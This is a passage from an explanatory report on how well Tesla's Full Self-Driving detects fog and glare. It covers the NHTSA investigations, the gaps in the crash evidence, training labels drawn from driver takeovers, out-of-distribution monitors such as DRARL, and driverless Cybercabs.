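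An average like this is a poor measure of driving in fog. If 1% of the miles were driven in poor visibility, at five times the collision rate of other miles, the overall rate would be only 4% higher than if visibility had no effect. The figures also measure FSD together with its supervising driver, who may have compensated for many missed warnings.

Tesla has kept most of its technical evidence confidential. In a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covering data on eight incidents, it argued that publication would reveal how its software works, what data its cars record and how it investigates crashes, all of which could help competitors. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were completely redacted or contained requests for redaction. A company can have good commercial reasons for this, but it prevents outside researchers from checking Tesla's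 estimate of three crashes in nine or NHTSA's doubts about the update.

### What nine crashes leave open

The crashes show that the detector can fail, but not how often. If these nine were its only misses, its recall would be 99.1% if it had given timely warnings in 991 other dangerous situations, but 10% if it had given only one. Nobody has published the number of successful warnings. There were probably more than nine misses, because when an attentive driver brakes in time, there is no crash to investigate. NHTSA asked for the monthly miles driven in each mode, which would help to estimate a crash rate, but estimating the rate in poor visibility would also require the miles driven in fog, glare and dust.

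The investigation also covers every version of FSD, so it doesn't test any single controller or detector. Poor visibility is only one kind of unfamiliarity, and NHTSA calls the conditions in these crashes common, so Tesla's training data may well contain many examples of them. The agency's definition of reduced visibility excludes ordinary darkness and rain, which headlights and wipers can handle. It therefore excludes the night driving on which Amini and colleagues tested their VAE, and it would also exclude an overturned lorry in clear view.

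FSD can also fail for reasons other than poor visibility. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, into cases such as cars driving through red lights. Even a perfect visibility detector might have given no warning in many of these cases.

A correct detection helps only if the rest of the system uses it properly. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes simulator tests of openpilot, a driver-assistance system. About one simulation in 10,000 ended with the car less than a tenth of a second from a collision. In one failure, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly output high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner made poor use of this uncertainty and accelerated into that car. The researchers could locate the fault between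 perception and planning because they had access to openpilot's code. In the Tesla crashes, the public evidence doesn't show whether any part of the software had detected the problem before the alert.

### Learning from drivers who take over

Crashes are too rare to train or test most monitors, but test drivers take over from self-driving cars more often. Each takeover, or disengagement, could serve as a labelled example of failure, and a network could learn to predict takeovers from what the car recorded in the seconds before them.

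However, labels based on drivers' takeovers are unreliable. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that imperfect human supervision creates both false positives and false negatives. A nervous driver may take over when the car would have coped, while an inattentive one may miss a mistake that has no consequences. A network trained on such labels would partly learn to predict when the driver is nervous. The labels Hecker and colleagues used in 2018 avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's decision to take over.

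*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an earlier finding that companies' public disengagement reports were repetitive and often contained too little information to reconstruct what had happened.

One way to clean up the labels is to check whether anything unusual preceded the takeover. *DRARL* (2025) does this with an out-of-distribution test on the movements of other road users instead of on camera images. A generative model produces 1,000 possible future states for each road user, and the program fits a probability distribution to them. An actual movement with a probability below 0.01% becomes a candidate cause of the takeover. In one case, a pedestrian who seemed about to give way suddenly sped up, and in another, a vehicle expected to stay in its lane cut in.

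The method correctly classified 2,221 of 2,400 frames (92.5%) from "casual" disengagements and 568 of 600 (94.7%) from disengagements that the driving policy had not caused. These rates are hard to interpret on their own. If a frame counts as casual whenever no movement is flagged, a detector that never flagged anything would score 100% on the first test. The very low threshold also makes the result depend on the shape of the fitted distribution, as with SelfOracle's Gamma curve.

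As the cars improve, takeovers also become scarce. On the 2025 earnings call, a Tesla engineer said that test cars in Austin could go many days without an intervention, which made it hard to tell whether a new version was better or worse. At one intervention per 10,000 miles, the figure Musk used as an illustration, collecting 100 examples would take a million miles. Tesla was therefore also building simulations, some with generated video.

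### Cars with no driver to warn

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. These cars have no driver to warn and no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so if the cameras' view deteriorates, they have to slow down, stop or find another safe response by themselves.

Stopping isn't always safe either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two deaths in crashes where Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it's unclear whether a monitor stopped the cars, the driving software made a mistake or something else happened.

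NHTSA is also examining the Cybercab. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) concerns how Tesla certified a car without conventional controls under federal safety standards, and does not cover how the car recognises fog or glare.
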